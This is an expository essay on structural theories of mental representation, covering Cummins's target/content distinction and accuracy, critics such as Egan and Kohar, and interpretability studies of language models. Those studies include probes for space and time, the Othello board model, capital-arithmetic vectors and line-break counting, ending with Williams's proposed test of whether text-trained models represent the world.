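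A user's intention can settle cases that nothing else can. If someone using the diagram of three stations decides that the left-hand dot stands for Ashford, then it does. But intentions can conflict. A lost walker may intend her map to represent both the valley she is in and Glen Farr, without realising that these are different valleys. Appealing to intentions would also be circular in the case of a brain, and Cummins says that his intenders do not literally intend anything.

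Cummins's proposal combines two of these ideas. The mechanism's function supplies a description, such as "the current position" or "the maze the rat is in", and the target is whatever in the world satisfies it. This seems the best account of the trained rat, and it explains why the target changes when someone moves the animal even though its map stays the same. But the dispute over history still applies, because the proposal needs an account of what gives the mechanism its function.

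### Degrees of accuracy

A sentence is usually either true or false, but a map can be more or less accurate. In *More about Error*, a chapter of the same book, Cummins defines accuracy as a relation between a representation and its target. The map of Aldby, Borrow and Carden should have gaps of 2, 3 and 4 centimetres. Suppose three villages elsewhere lie in a straight line, each 20 kilometres from the next, and a map with gaps of 2, 2 and 4 centimetres would fit them perfectly. If a misprint shrinks the 3-centimetre gap towards 2, the map fits the villages better but becomes less accurate, because its target is still Aldby, Borrow and Carden.

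If a sheet represented whatever it fitted best, its subject would change at 2.5 centimetres. At 2.6 it would be a poor map of the three towns, and at 2.4 a slightly less poor map of villages the driver has never heard of. If we separate target from content, the target stays the same, and the sheet misplaces Carden relative to Aldby by 4 kilometres at 2.6 and by 6 kilometres at 2.4. A sheet of randomly scattered dots could have that target too, though its structure would help the driver only by luck. An account that requires exploitation can deny that such a sheet is a structural representation.

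Some errors are unavoidable because the scheme of representation contains nothing that fits the target. Cummins calls these **forced errors**, a term he borrows from tennis. For example, no flat map can keep every distance on the globe in proportion. An unforced error occurs when the scheme contains a correct representation but the system selects a different one. Practice may correct an unforced error, but correcting a forced one requires learning a new scheme.

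Accuracy also differs from effectiveness, meaning how well a representation serves its purpose. Cummins considers a field mouse that has to tell hawks from crows. Suppose it sees 95 crows and 5 hawks, and that a fast system and a slow one would both recognise every hawk. The fast system mistakes 40 crows for hawks, so it is right 60 times in 100. The slow one mistakes only 10, so it is right 90 times. If the slow system takes long enough for a hawk to strike, the mouse is better off with the fast one, even though it is less accurate.

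Cummins therefore rejects theories that define correct representation as representation that works. His objection is a problem for Lee and Calder's task-oriented approach, which takes the content to be, roughly, the conditions that must hold for the behaviour to succeed. Suppose a map shows a turning after 9 kilometres when it is really after 10, and the driver's faulty milometer reads 9 after 10 kilometres. The driver turns at the right place. Given that milometer, success requires a turning at 10 kilometres, so on this approach the map seems to be accurate. Cummins can say, more plausibly, that the map is wrong and a second error cancels the first. Lee and Calder could answer by counting only what the map contributes when everything else is working normally, but they would then have to appeal to function or history again to define "normally".

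### Whether similarity gives a structure content

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto think that arguing over which content a structure has is a distraction, because nobody has shown that similarity gives it any content. On their reconstruction, the structuralist reasons that a vehicle can mirror a target more or less accurately, so it has accuracy conditions, and anything with accuracy conditions has content. They object that people can use a similarity to make true or false claims without either of the similar things making a claim. For example, someone can work out the Moon's position from the level of the tide, but the tide does not thereby represent the Moon, accurately or inaccurately.

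Lee (2019), in *Structural representation and the two problems of content*, argues that structural accounts can explain both why a state has content and what determines that content. According to Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, part of Lee's case rests on error detection. On this argument, if a system adjusts its behaviour whenever its inner structure fails to match its surroundings, that is a reason to describe the structure as accurate or inaccurate. They reply with the example of a machine that tries one key after another until a lock turns. The machine responds to each mismatch and corrects it, but nothing in it represents the lock as having a certain shape.

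The example shows that correcting a mismatch is not enough, which is a problem for anyone who relies on error detection alone. It is a weaker objection to Gładziejewski's four conditions, which already exclude keys by requiring use in the target's absence. Lee and Calder agree that similarity alone is insufficient. They argue that calling a rat's map accurate or inaccurate captures how the map, the maze and the rat's success depend on one another, as it does for a tourist with a map of the Underground. If critics reserve the word "content" for something more, Lee and Calder offer to call theirs "schmontent". This preserves the explanation but concedes much of what Segundo-Ortin and Hutto wanted, since they never denied that similarity helps to cause success.

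### Whether content does any explaining

Matej Kohar argues that structural content has no place in constitutive mechanistic explanation. This common form of explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts and how they work together, as we explain a clock by its gears. Structural content depends on a resemblance between brain tissue and something usually outside the animal, so it is not local to the mechanism. The difficulty is clearest when the target is absent, or when the map is wrong and the resemblance does not exist. Kohar grants that content and behaviour depend on each other, and he allows a possible exception for emulators, whose targets are other parts of the same body.

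Kohar's objection has more force if we want to explain a single movement than if we want to explain success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski call similarity the "fuel of success", and a rat succeeds by reaching food, which involves the maze as well as the rat. But when the trained rat turns left in maze B, it does so because of how its cells are connected. Maze A may no longer exist, and mentioning it doesn't help to explain how the turn came about, though it does help to explain why the rat has those connections.

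The philosopher Frances Egan also doubts that content outside the system is explanatory, but for a different reason. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* describes computational theories as modelling the causal processes behind cognition as mathematical processes. On this view, the neural integrator's firing rates primarily stand for numbers, which the network integrates. If an engineer put the same circuit into a robot and gave it walking speed as input, the circuit would track distance travelled instead of eye position, but its mathematical content would be the same.

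Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out Egan's argument in order to answer it. For Egan, the theory proper consists of the mathematical function, the structures and steps that compute it, and facts about which inner states normally accompany which outer conditions. Anything further is a "gloss" that helps readers see why the theory matters. For instance, a scientist may say that a brain area represents faces, even though its activity correlates equally well with face-like shapes or with two dots above a curved line. Egan thinks the scientist picks "face" because it suits the topic, not because a natural relation singles out faces.

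Heemskerk accepts that content must meet two conditions to be part of the theory. First, scientists must use it to distinguish one state from another, so that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. Second, something other than convenience must determine the content. Heemskerk argues that content meets both conditions in Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition, because what the system itself can discriminate and decode limits what its states can represent. If so, content is more than a gloss in at least some research, which is all Heemskerk claims.

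Egan can explain the trained rat's failure without mentioning content. The rat's brain computes a short route correctly, but the usual correspondence between its cells and its surroundings does not hold in maze B. This explanation is hard to distinguish from saying that the rat has applied a map of one maze to another. The remaining disagreement is whether the facts about correspondence determine a single content or the scientist chooses it. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, also suggests that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows.

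Structuralists have often claimed that their theories avoid a circularity in theories based on detectors. On detector theories, they say, a state has its content partly because of what the system does with it, so citing the content to explain what the system does would be circular. Resemblance seems to avoid this problem because it depends on the vehicle's own structure. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, reply that the two kinds of theory are on a par in making content determinate and in giving it a causal role. In later work, Nirshberg argues that structural theories are themselves theories of use. A map of Chicago helps a visitor only if she uses it for Chicago, and structuralists too rely on use to narrow down the many things a structure resembles.

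Nirshberg's argument removes the claimed advantage but doesn't show that content explains nothing. The explanation need not be circular if use only selects among things that a structure already resembles, but a theory of detectors can likewise let use select among things that a state already indicates. Structuralists can partly avoid the problem by adopting Cummins's distinction and saying that use fixes the target while structure fixes the content. A map of Sydney then keeps its content wherever anyone uses it, but that content also includes any other city with the same layout.

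## Which internal relations language models have and use

A language model is a neural network trained, usually on a very large body of text, to predict the next **token** (a word or part of a word). Researchers can record every activation inside the network, change any of them and run the same sentence again. They could therefore alter only the relation between two vehicles, which is very hard to do in a rat, but most experiments so far have done something easier.

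### Present, usable and used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things researchers may mean when they say that a network represents something. The first is that an internal state carries information about the thing. The second is that the information matters to the system's goals and is in a format that later stages could easily use. The third is that later stages actually use it.

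The signals leaving the eye carry information about whether a cat is in view, because the rest of the brain works this out from them. But doing so takes many stages of processing, so the information is not yet in a usable format. Further along in the visual system, a weighted sum of firing rates may be enough to identify the cat. Even then, the animal might not use this information. For example, a rat's brain could carry easily decodable details about the texture of a maze's walls that play no part in its search for food.

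A correlation between a state and a thing supports only the claim that the state carries information about the thing. If a simple decoder can extract the information, that supports the claim that it is usable. Baker and colleagues put representational similarity analysis at this level too, because it compares the formats of two systems without showing that anything in either system depends on them. To show that a system uses the information, researchers usually have to change the state and observe the effect, as they did with area MT in monkeys.

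Baker and colleagues think that each of these notions suits some kind of research. A structuralist, however, needs evidence of use, because exploitation is a kind of use, and needs to know what the network is using. If researchers change one activation vector and the output changes, they have shown that the output depends on that state, as a fan may depend on the height of a thermometer's column. This doesn't show that anything depends on how one state compares with another.

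### Directions and dot products

Mallory argues that there is no single answer to what the vehicles in a language model are. English has words that refer to objects and sentences that can be true, and a neural network may likewise contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Some have no useful structure. For example, software replaces each token with a number from a list before the model processes text, and token 500 need not be more like token 501 than like token 9. Mallory also distinguishes what a network stores in its weights, which normally stay fixed after training, from what its activation vectors carry on a particular run.

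One of Mallory's vehicles is a direction in activation space. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an example that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Activity along one direction rose when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or included a picture of it. When researchers amplified this activity, the model named the bridge when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's. The model clearly uses this direction, but the researchers changed only this one state and did not test its relation to any other.

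Mallory's other main vehicle is the relation between two activation vectors. The network design behind most language models, the transformer, contains **attention heads**, which let the processing of one token draw on earlier tokens. To work out how much to take from each, a head computes a dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results:

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

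Take the points for the lion (0.7, 0.7), the tiger (0.8, 0.6) and the lorry (0.1, 0.2), and suppose that "tiger" is the current word and the other two came earlier:

tiger · lion = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.98

tiger · lorry = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20

The head turns these scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The lion gets 2.66 / (2.66 + 1.22), or about 69 per cent, and the lorry gets 31 per cent. The head therefore passes on mostly information about the lion. Real heads work the same way, except that they scale the scores first and can also draw on the current token.

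To see that the score depends on a relation, suppose we turn either vector, or both, through a quarter of a circle.

| | Tiger at (0.8, 0.6) | Tiger at (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Lion at (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Lion at (−0.7, 0.7) | −0.14 | 0.98 |

Turning one vector lowers the attention score, and turning the other as well restores it. The two maps and two mazes showed the same pattern. An attention head therefore has what Shea calls relation-sensitivity.

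A dot product is not quite a distance, although Mallory describes attention as making distances available. The lion vector's dot product with itself is 0.98, the same as with the tiger vector, because the tiger vector is slightly longer. A higher dot product always means a smaller distance only when the vectors have equal length. A head also multiplies both vectors by learned tables of numbers before comparing them, so training can make it respond to relations other than closeness. A high score may only help the head find the right word to copy from, but Mallory requires that in a structural representation the relation between the vectors also stand for a relation between the things they represent.

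Mallory contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that processes one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a single vector h. When a new token x arrives, a simple recurrent network computes

new h = φ(Ah + Bx),

where A and B are tables of learned weights and φ is a function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". Mallory says that such a network has no operation for computing the relation between two vectors. The formula does indeed contain no dot product of h and x. But suppose that one number in h is 3, the matching number in x is 5, and the weights make a unit compute φ(x − h). The unit gives 2, and if we swap the numbers it gives 0, so it responds to whether the new number is greater than the old one. Multiplication is also within reach, because

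xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²],

and enough simple units can approximate the squares. Some recurrent networks even have gates that multiply one signal by another.

Mallory's claim is therefore right about the operations that the design supplies, but wrong if it means that a recurrent network could never learn to exploit a relation. Such a network cannot compare the current token with each earlier one separately, because only traces of the earlier ones survive in h. Recurrent networks can have the relations, though. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites a 2013 finding that, in a recurrent language model, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". But the researchers did that arithmetic, so the finding does not show that the network used the relation.

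### What a probe measures

A **probe** is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. The network itself does not change. Suppose we run thousands of place names through a language model, store the activations in a table A and list the places' true coordinates in a table Y. A linear probe is a table of weights W that makes

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the examples. Researchers then test the probe on names it has not seen. They often report R², which is 1 if every prediction is perfect and 0 if the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

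A high R² can be less impressive than it looks. A place name ending in "-ville" suggests certain countries, so a probe might do fairly well even if the network had added nothing to the spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best possible from all of it:

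share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on transformers that learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. A probe for the studies' combined precision scored 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on a different kind of data. The new data contained less information, and the network captured about the same share of it. The floor for the probe's score rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share recovered was (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78 on the familiar data and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82 on the new data.

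Garg also rechecked four influential probing studies of language models, including ones on geography and the board game Othello, using baselines computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others. Even a probe score far above its baseline would show only that the information is in the model and easy to extract.

### Colours, places and dates

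Early studies of structure in language models mostly looked for structural spaces. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They used the 18 most common colour terms from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples.

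Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons that two lists of similarities order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. When the colour words appeared in sentences with controlled wording, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.24 and 0.23. The higher score means that about 62 per cent of the comparisons agreed and 38 per cent did not. This is a modest match, but the correlations were no longer significant when the colours were shuffled.

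Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Fixed word vectors from the program fastText scored 0.23, and counts of which words occur near one another scored up to 0.17. The gap was also small with linear probes. After subtracting the score a probe could reach with randomly reassigned colours, Abdou and colleagues got at best 0.76 for BERT in the controlled sentences and between 0.70 and 0.72 for the simpler methods. The models have a structural space for colour words, but these measurements do not show that anything in the models depends on the distances in that space, or even on its individual points.

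Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in existing models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They ran tens of thousands of names through the models and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each name. The table gives the results for the largest Llama-2 model (70 billion parameters).

| What the probe predicted | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
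|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Because the nonlinear probes barely improved on the linear ones, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models encode place and time linearly. They also recognized that the map might exist only in the probe. Suppose the model had one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on, but nothing about where these countries are. A probe could learn to output the middle of France whenever the first direction was active. It would score well, but it would have learned the geography from its own training data.

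To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from the probe's training. They measured error as roughly the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a withheld country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model has a spatial layout of its own, since a hierarchy of regional directions could produce a similar result.

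They also found a neuron in a smaller Llama-2 model whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its activity at various levels while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". This could change the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. But the experiment altered one state at a time and did not require the model to compare two dates. On Shea's account, the neuron's states could be an organised family like the bees' dances without being structural representations.

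*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) suggests that the straight lines were a simplification. It uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States to fit curves and curved surfaces to the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Curvature matters for any claim that distances represent something. If the years lay on a semicircle, the straight line from 1950 to 2020 would be about 64 per cent as long as the path through the years in between. Anyone who claims that distance in the network stands for time has to specify which distance they mean, and a probe alone could not show which one the network uses.

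### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board with 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without a board or any rules. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent for a network trained only on games that used three of the four possible opening moves.

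Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares, while nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. A nonlinear probe may do a lot of computing itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, worked out the board. But the same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25.4 per cent of squares on an untrained network, so it could not reconstruct the board accurately from just any record of the moves.

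Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect whether it was black or white. Suppose the network marks the current player's discs with +1 and the opponent's with −1. A black disc then gets +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no single cut-off can identify black discs on both. A linear probe works well when it is trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy without relying on labelled boards.

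To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until their probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in every later layer, because those layers could otherwise use traces of the original board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build the board while using what is already there.

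The Othello network may contain a structural map, because a single activation vector has a part for each square. It may also run a structural simulation, because the vector changes from move to move as the board does. But the intervention changed only a single state, what the network registered about one square. To find legal moves, the network must combine squares that lie in a line, but its weights could simply list which squares go together. To show that it uses a map's layout, researchers would have to find a relation between the parts for neighbouring squares and alter it without altering what the network registers about any square. They would then have to test whether the network checks for trapped discs along the wrong lines.

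### Moving from countries to capitals

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) offers a better candidate for a relation that matters. It studies GPT2-Medium, a small language model whose layers each add to the current activation vector. When the model was asked for the capital of Poland, the vector at first favoured the word "Poland". After layer 19 added to it, the vector favoured "Warsaw".

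Suppose that Poland is at (2, 1) and Warsaw at (2, 4), so adding (0, 3) leads from Poland to Warsaw. If China is at (5, 1), the same addition leads to Beijing if Beijing is at (5, 4), but not if it is at (8, 2). The addition can therefore work for many countries only if their capitals lie in roughly the same direction and at roughly the same distance from them.

Merullo and colleagues copied the addition and substituted it for the model's own in several layers while the model continued a meaningless string of words containing another country's name. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth to third among the model's predictions, and it ranked first in 21.3 per cent of cases. The copied addition had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, perhaps because the model only weakly linked the country to its capital. It could also produce the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

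This result bears mainly on structural simulation, because a change of state mirrors the relation between a country and its capital. It also shows more than the neuron for release dates did, since the same change works from many starting points. But the network produces the vector for Warsaw from the vector for Poland, and no component compares the two. That might satisfy Cummins, but it does not meet Shea's requirement of relation-sensitivity. The failures also suggest that the pattern holds for only some countries.

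Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to move cities on the map inside the model GPT-Neo. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then changed the activations for Tokyo until a probe located it nearer to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not enough to change its answer.

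Chen and colleagues also tested the model's own next word after a phrase saying that a city "is located in the country of". Changing the activations so that the probe located each city more accurately raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, or about two cities in a thousand. Changing them in the opposite direction reduced its accuracy to almost zero. They suggest that the model was already close to its best, so only losing spatial information could make much difference. But some of the collapse may be general damage, because there is only one correct location to move towards, while 80 steps away from it can lead to activations unlike any the model normally produces. Random changes had no effect in the test with the classifier, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

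Although the experiment concerns a structural space, it shows at most that the state for each city matters. Moving Tokyo changes its distance from every other city, but the classifier and the prompt each involved one city at a time, so neither result had to depend on those distances. A better test would have been to ask which of two cities is closer to a third.

### Counting characters in a line

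The strongest evidence that a language model uses a relation comes from predicting line breaks. Some documents start a new line whenever the next word would make the current line too long. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts these breaks in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one of their examples, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. A person can see the margin, but the model receives only a series of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

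Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the averages do not lie on a straight line. If they did, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line was very long. A curve can keep them apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. Ten features are each most active over a certain range of counts, and these ranges overlap, much as place cells are each most active along one stretch of a track.

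The model represents the line width on a separate, similar curve, which appears at the token for the end of the previous line. To compute how near the margin is, the model has to compare a point on one curve with a point on the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the attention heads that do this boundary heads.

A circle is enough to show how the comparison works. Let each character count for 6 degrees, so that a count of c is the point (cos 6c°, sin 6c°), and let a width of w be the point at 6w degrees. The dot product of two such points is the cosine of the angle between them, which is greatest when the count equals the width. That would be too late, because the model needs some warning. Suppose a head first turns the count forward by 30 degrees, or five characters. The score is then

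cos(6(w − c − 5)°),

which is greatest when five characters remain. A second head might turn the count by 60 degrees, so that its score is greatest when ten remain.

| Count | Width | Characters left | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 35 | 40 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 48 | 50 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | −0.87 | −0.50 |

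The first two rows have different counts and widths but the same scores, because the same number of characters remains. Numbers on straight lines would instead give products of 45 × 50 = 2,250 and 35 × 40 = 1,400, and no cut-off on the product could pick out the lines with five characters left. The next two rows show why one head is not enough. The first head gives the same score for two characters and for eight, but the second gives them different scores.

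Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement in the model's weights. Before a boundary head acts, the vectors for counts and widths are only slightly aligned (their highest cosine is about 0.25). After the head's learned weights turn them, each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. Different boundary heads use different offsets, and one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

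The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. In the example, eight characters remain. "Tin" needs four including the space, giving the point (8, 4), and "aluminum" needs nine, giving (8, 9). A straight line can separate the words that fit from those that do not. When Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations and applied it to real text, it ranked a place with a line break above one without in about 91 per cent of comparisons. The model also has to estimate the length of "aluminum" before it outputs either the word or a line break, which is at least a weak form of using a representation in its target's absence.

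Several interventions support this account. Removing the dimensions that carry the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. At the end of the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another, which changed whether the model started a new line. Changing its estimate of the remaining characters had the same effect.

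Gurnee and colleagues also produced something like an optical illusion in the model. In records of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. When they inserted these symbols into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, heads that normally link one line ending to the previous one shifted part of their attention to the symbols, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the other 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect. The pairs that disrupted the prediction most tended to be those that drew the most attention away from the previous line ending.

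The counts and widths each form a structural space, and the relation between a point in one and a point in the other stands for the relation between the text so far and the margin. This fits both Shea's and Mallory's requirements better than any of the other results. The evidence for the relation comes mainly from the weights of the boundary heads and from the model's ability to adapt to every width that Gurnee and colleagues tried, from 15 to 150 characters. The interventions changed only one quantity at a time, and a direct test would change both. If the model has reached 42 characters on a 50-character line, raising only the count to 52 should make it start a new line even before "tin", and raising only the width to 60 should make it print "aluminum". Raising both by ten should leave its predictions unchanged.

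## Whether a text-trained model's structure represents the world or only language

Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks using a relation between a stretch of text and its margin. A model trained only on text can evidently represent text. It is less clear that the arrangement of city names inside such a model represents the cities' positions, since the model has only received words about the cities.

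### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to occur together. It then cuts B off and answers A itself, with messages much like the ones B would have sent. But the octopus has never come across a coconut, so when A mentions coconuts, it has no way to connect the word with the thing. Bender and Koller think a text-trained language model is in the same position.

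They asked whether such a system understands language, not whether its inner states represent anything outside language. But Williams points out that the same difficulty arises for inner states, and that it is greatest if a state can represent something only through a causal or informational link to it.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard answered the octopus argument in 2023 by appealing to structure. According to Williams, his reply is that matches between a model's inner states and parts of the world are grounds for saying that the model represents those parts. Suppose A and B often mention that it takes two minutes to walk from the hut to the spring, three from the hut to the beach and four from the spring to the beach. The octopus could arrange its states for the three words so that the distances between them are in the ratio 2:3:4, which would give it an accurate map of part of an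 island it has never seen.

The example shows that messages alone can produce a match. But the same three states also match Aldby, Borrow and Carden, so matching the island isn't enough to make the states about it.

### A match with words or with things

Williams accepts that language models contain structures that match the world, but thinks it is too quick to infer that they represent it. Some matches may be coincidences, and others may be by-products. If the statistics of a language match some part of the world, any structure that matches the statistics will also match that part of the world, even if only the match with the statistics contributes to the model's performance.

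The seasons show how this could happen. Suppose we count how often each pair of season words occurs on the same page in a large collection of text, and get these figures per hundred pages:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Summer | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Winter | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

We can treat each row as a point with four coordinates. The distance from spring to summer is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4, and the distance from spring to autumn is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66. Neighbouring seasons are always 4 apart and opposite seasons are always about 5.66 apart. These are the side and diagonal of a square, so the seasons lie evenly around a circle in the right order, although the calculation used only word counts.

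*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds the same effect on a larger scale. How often two words for times or places occur together depends mainly on how far apart the times or places are. The paper proves that, in simple models of word meaning, this pattern produces circles for times that repeat, open curves for historical time and curved sheets for places on a map. Its predictions also hold for a range of larger models.

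*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests earlier studies by rerunning their analyses with static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. Static vectors give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. They pass several checks that the original studies had used to rule out an explanation in terms of words. Where language models do better, the paper examines whether they only sort places into countries more accurately or also order the places within each country, as a map would have to.

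The match with the world may still be genuine. Real text would give counts like those in the table because the seasons follow one another and people write accordingly. The model then matches both the text and the year, and it is hard to say which match determines what its structure represents.

Williams answers with the requirement, from Shea's account of exploitation, that success depend on the match. This excludes targets that the structure matches only by accident. The distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the brain might respond to the distances between its own states. But the frog's success at catching flies would not depend on the asteroids.

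### When Poland moves its capital

To apply this requirement to a language model, we have to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear the news, so most keep writing that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is now a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is still right if the task is to predict the next word.

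Williams settles what the task is by looking at the model's training, much as Shea looks at an animal's history of selection and learning. In **pre-training**, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is

−ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token).

Suppose that 95 of every 100 new documents still say "Warsaw" and 5 say "Kraków". A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Kraków" 0.02 has an average penalty of about 0.30. If it swaps them, its penalty rises to about 3.72. Further pre-training would therefore push a model that had the right answer, "Kraków", back towards the wrong one, "Warsaw", because pre-training fits the model to likely text, which is often but not always true.

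Many developers then train the model on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to give answers that this network scores highly. People prefer some answers because they are true. Williams concludes that truth helps to cause the model's later behaviour, so producing true answers can be among its tasks. For a model trained this way, answering "Warsaw" would be a failure.

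This is a reasonable way to distinguish the tasks, but training on human feedback rewards what people believe, and is sensitive to the facts only as far as people know or check them. People who had not heard about Kraków would go on preferring "Warsaw". Williams could reply that the same point applies to animals, whose history can make catching food the standard of success even though they sometimes catch something else.

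We also can't infer how a model performs a task from the task alone. If a model with only pre-training has to continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real locations of cities and then distort them, because that is a good way to predict what the narrator would say. And a model trained to give true answers might get them entirely from patterns in words.

### An experiment to separate the two

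Williams therefore proposes an intervention in which researchers adjust the geometry of a layer of the model in two ways, once to match the facts more closely and once to match the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on the model's success. This is possible only where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

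Suppose a model's score before any adjustment is 0.60. The invented figures below show what each hypothesis would lead us to expect.

| | Score after moving the geometry towards the facts | Score after moving it towards word statistics |
|---|---|---|
| The model exploits the match with the facts | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| The model exploits the match with word statistics | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Loosening each match should lower the score, and the drop should be larger for whichever match the model exploits. The score has to suit the training, so for a model that has only been pre-trained, it should measure the probability the model assigns to the words that actually come next, and for a model trained on human feedback, it should measure how often the answers are true.

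Williams cites no study that has done this. The closest is the experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved cities on the map inside GPT-Neo. But they scored the model on whether it named the right country, although it had only been trained to predict text. They also adjusted only the match with real locations, so there was no rival match to compare it with. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner treat the Othello network as good evidence that a network can exploit a structural match with a game board, but they call the claim that language models do so with the real world "more controversial".

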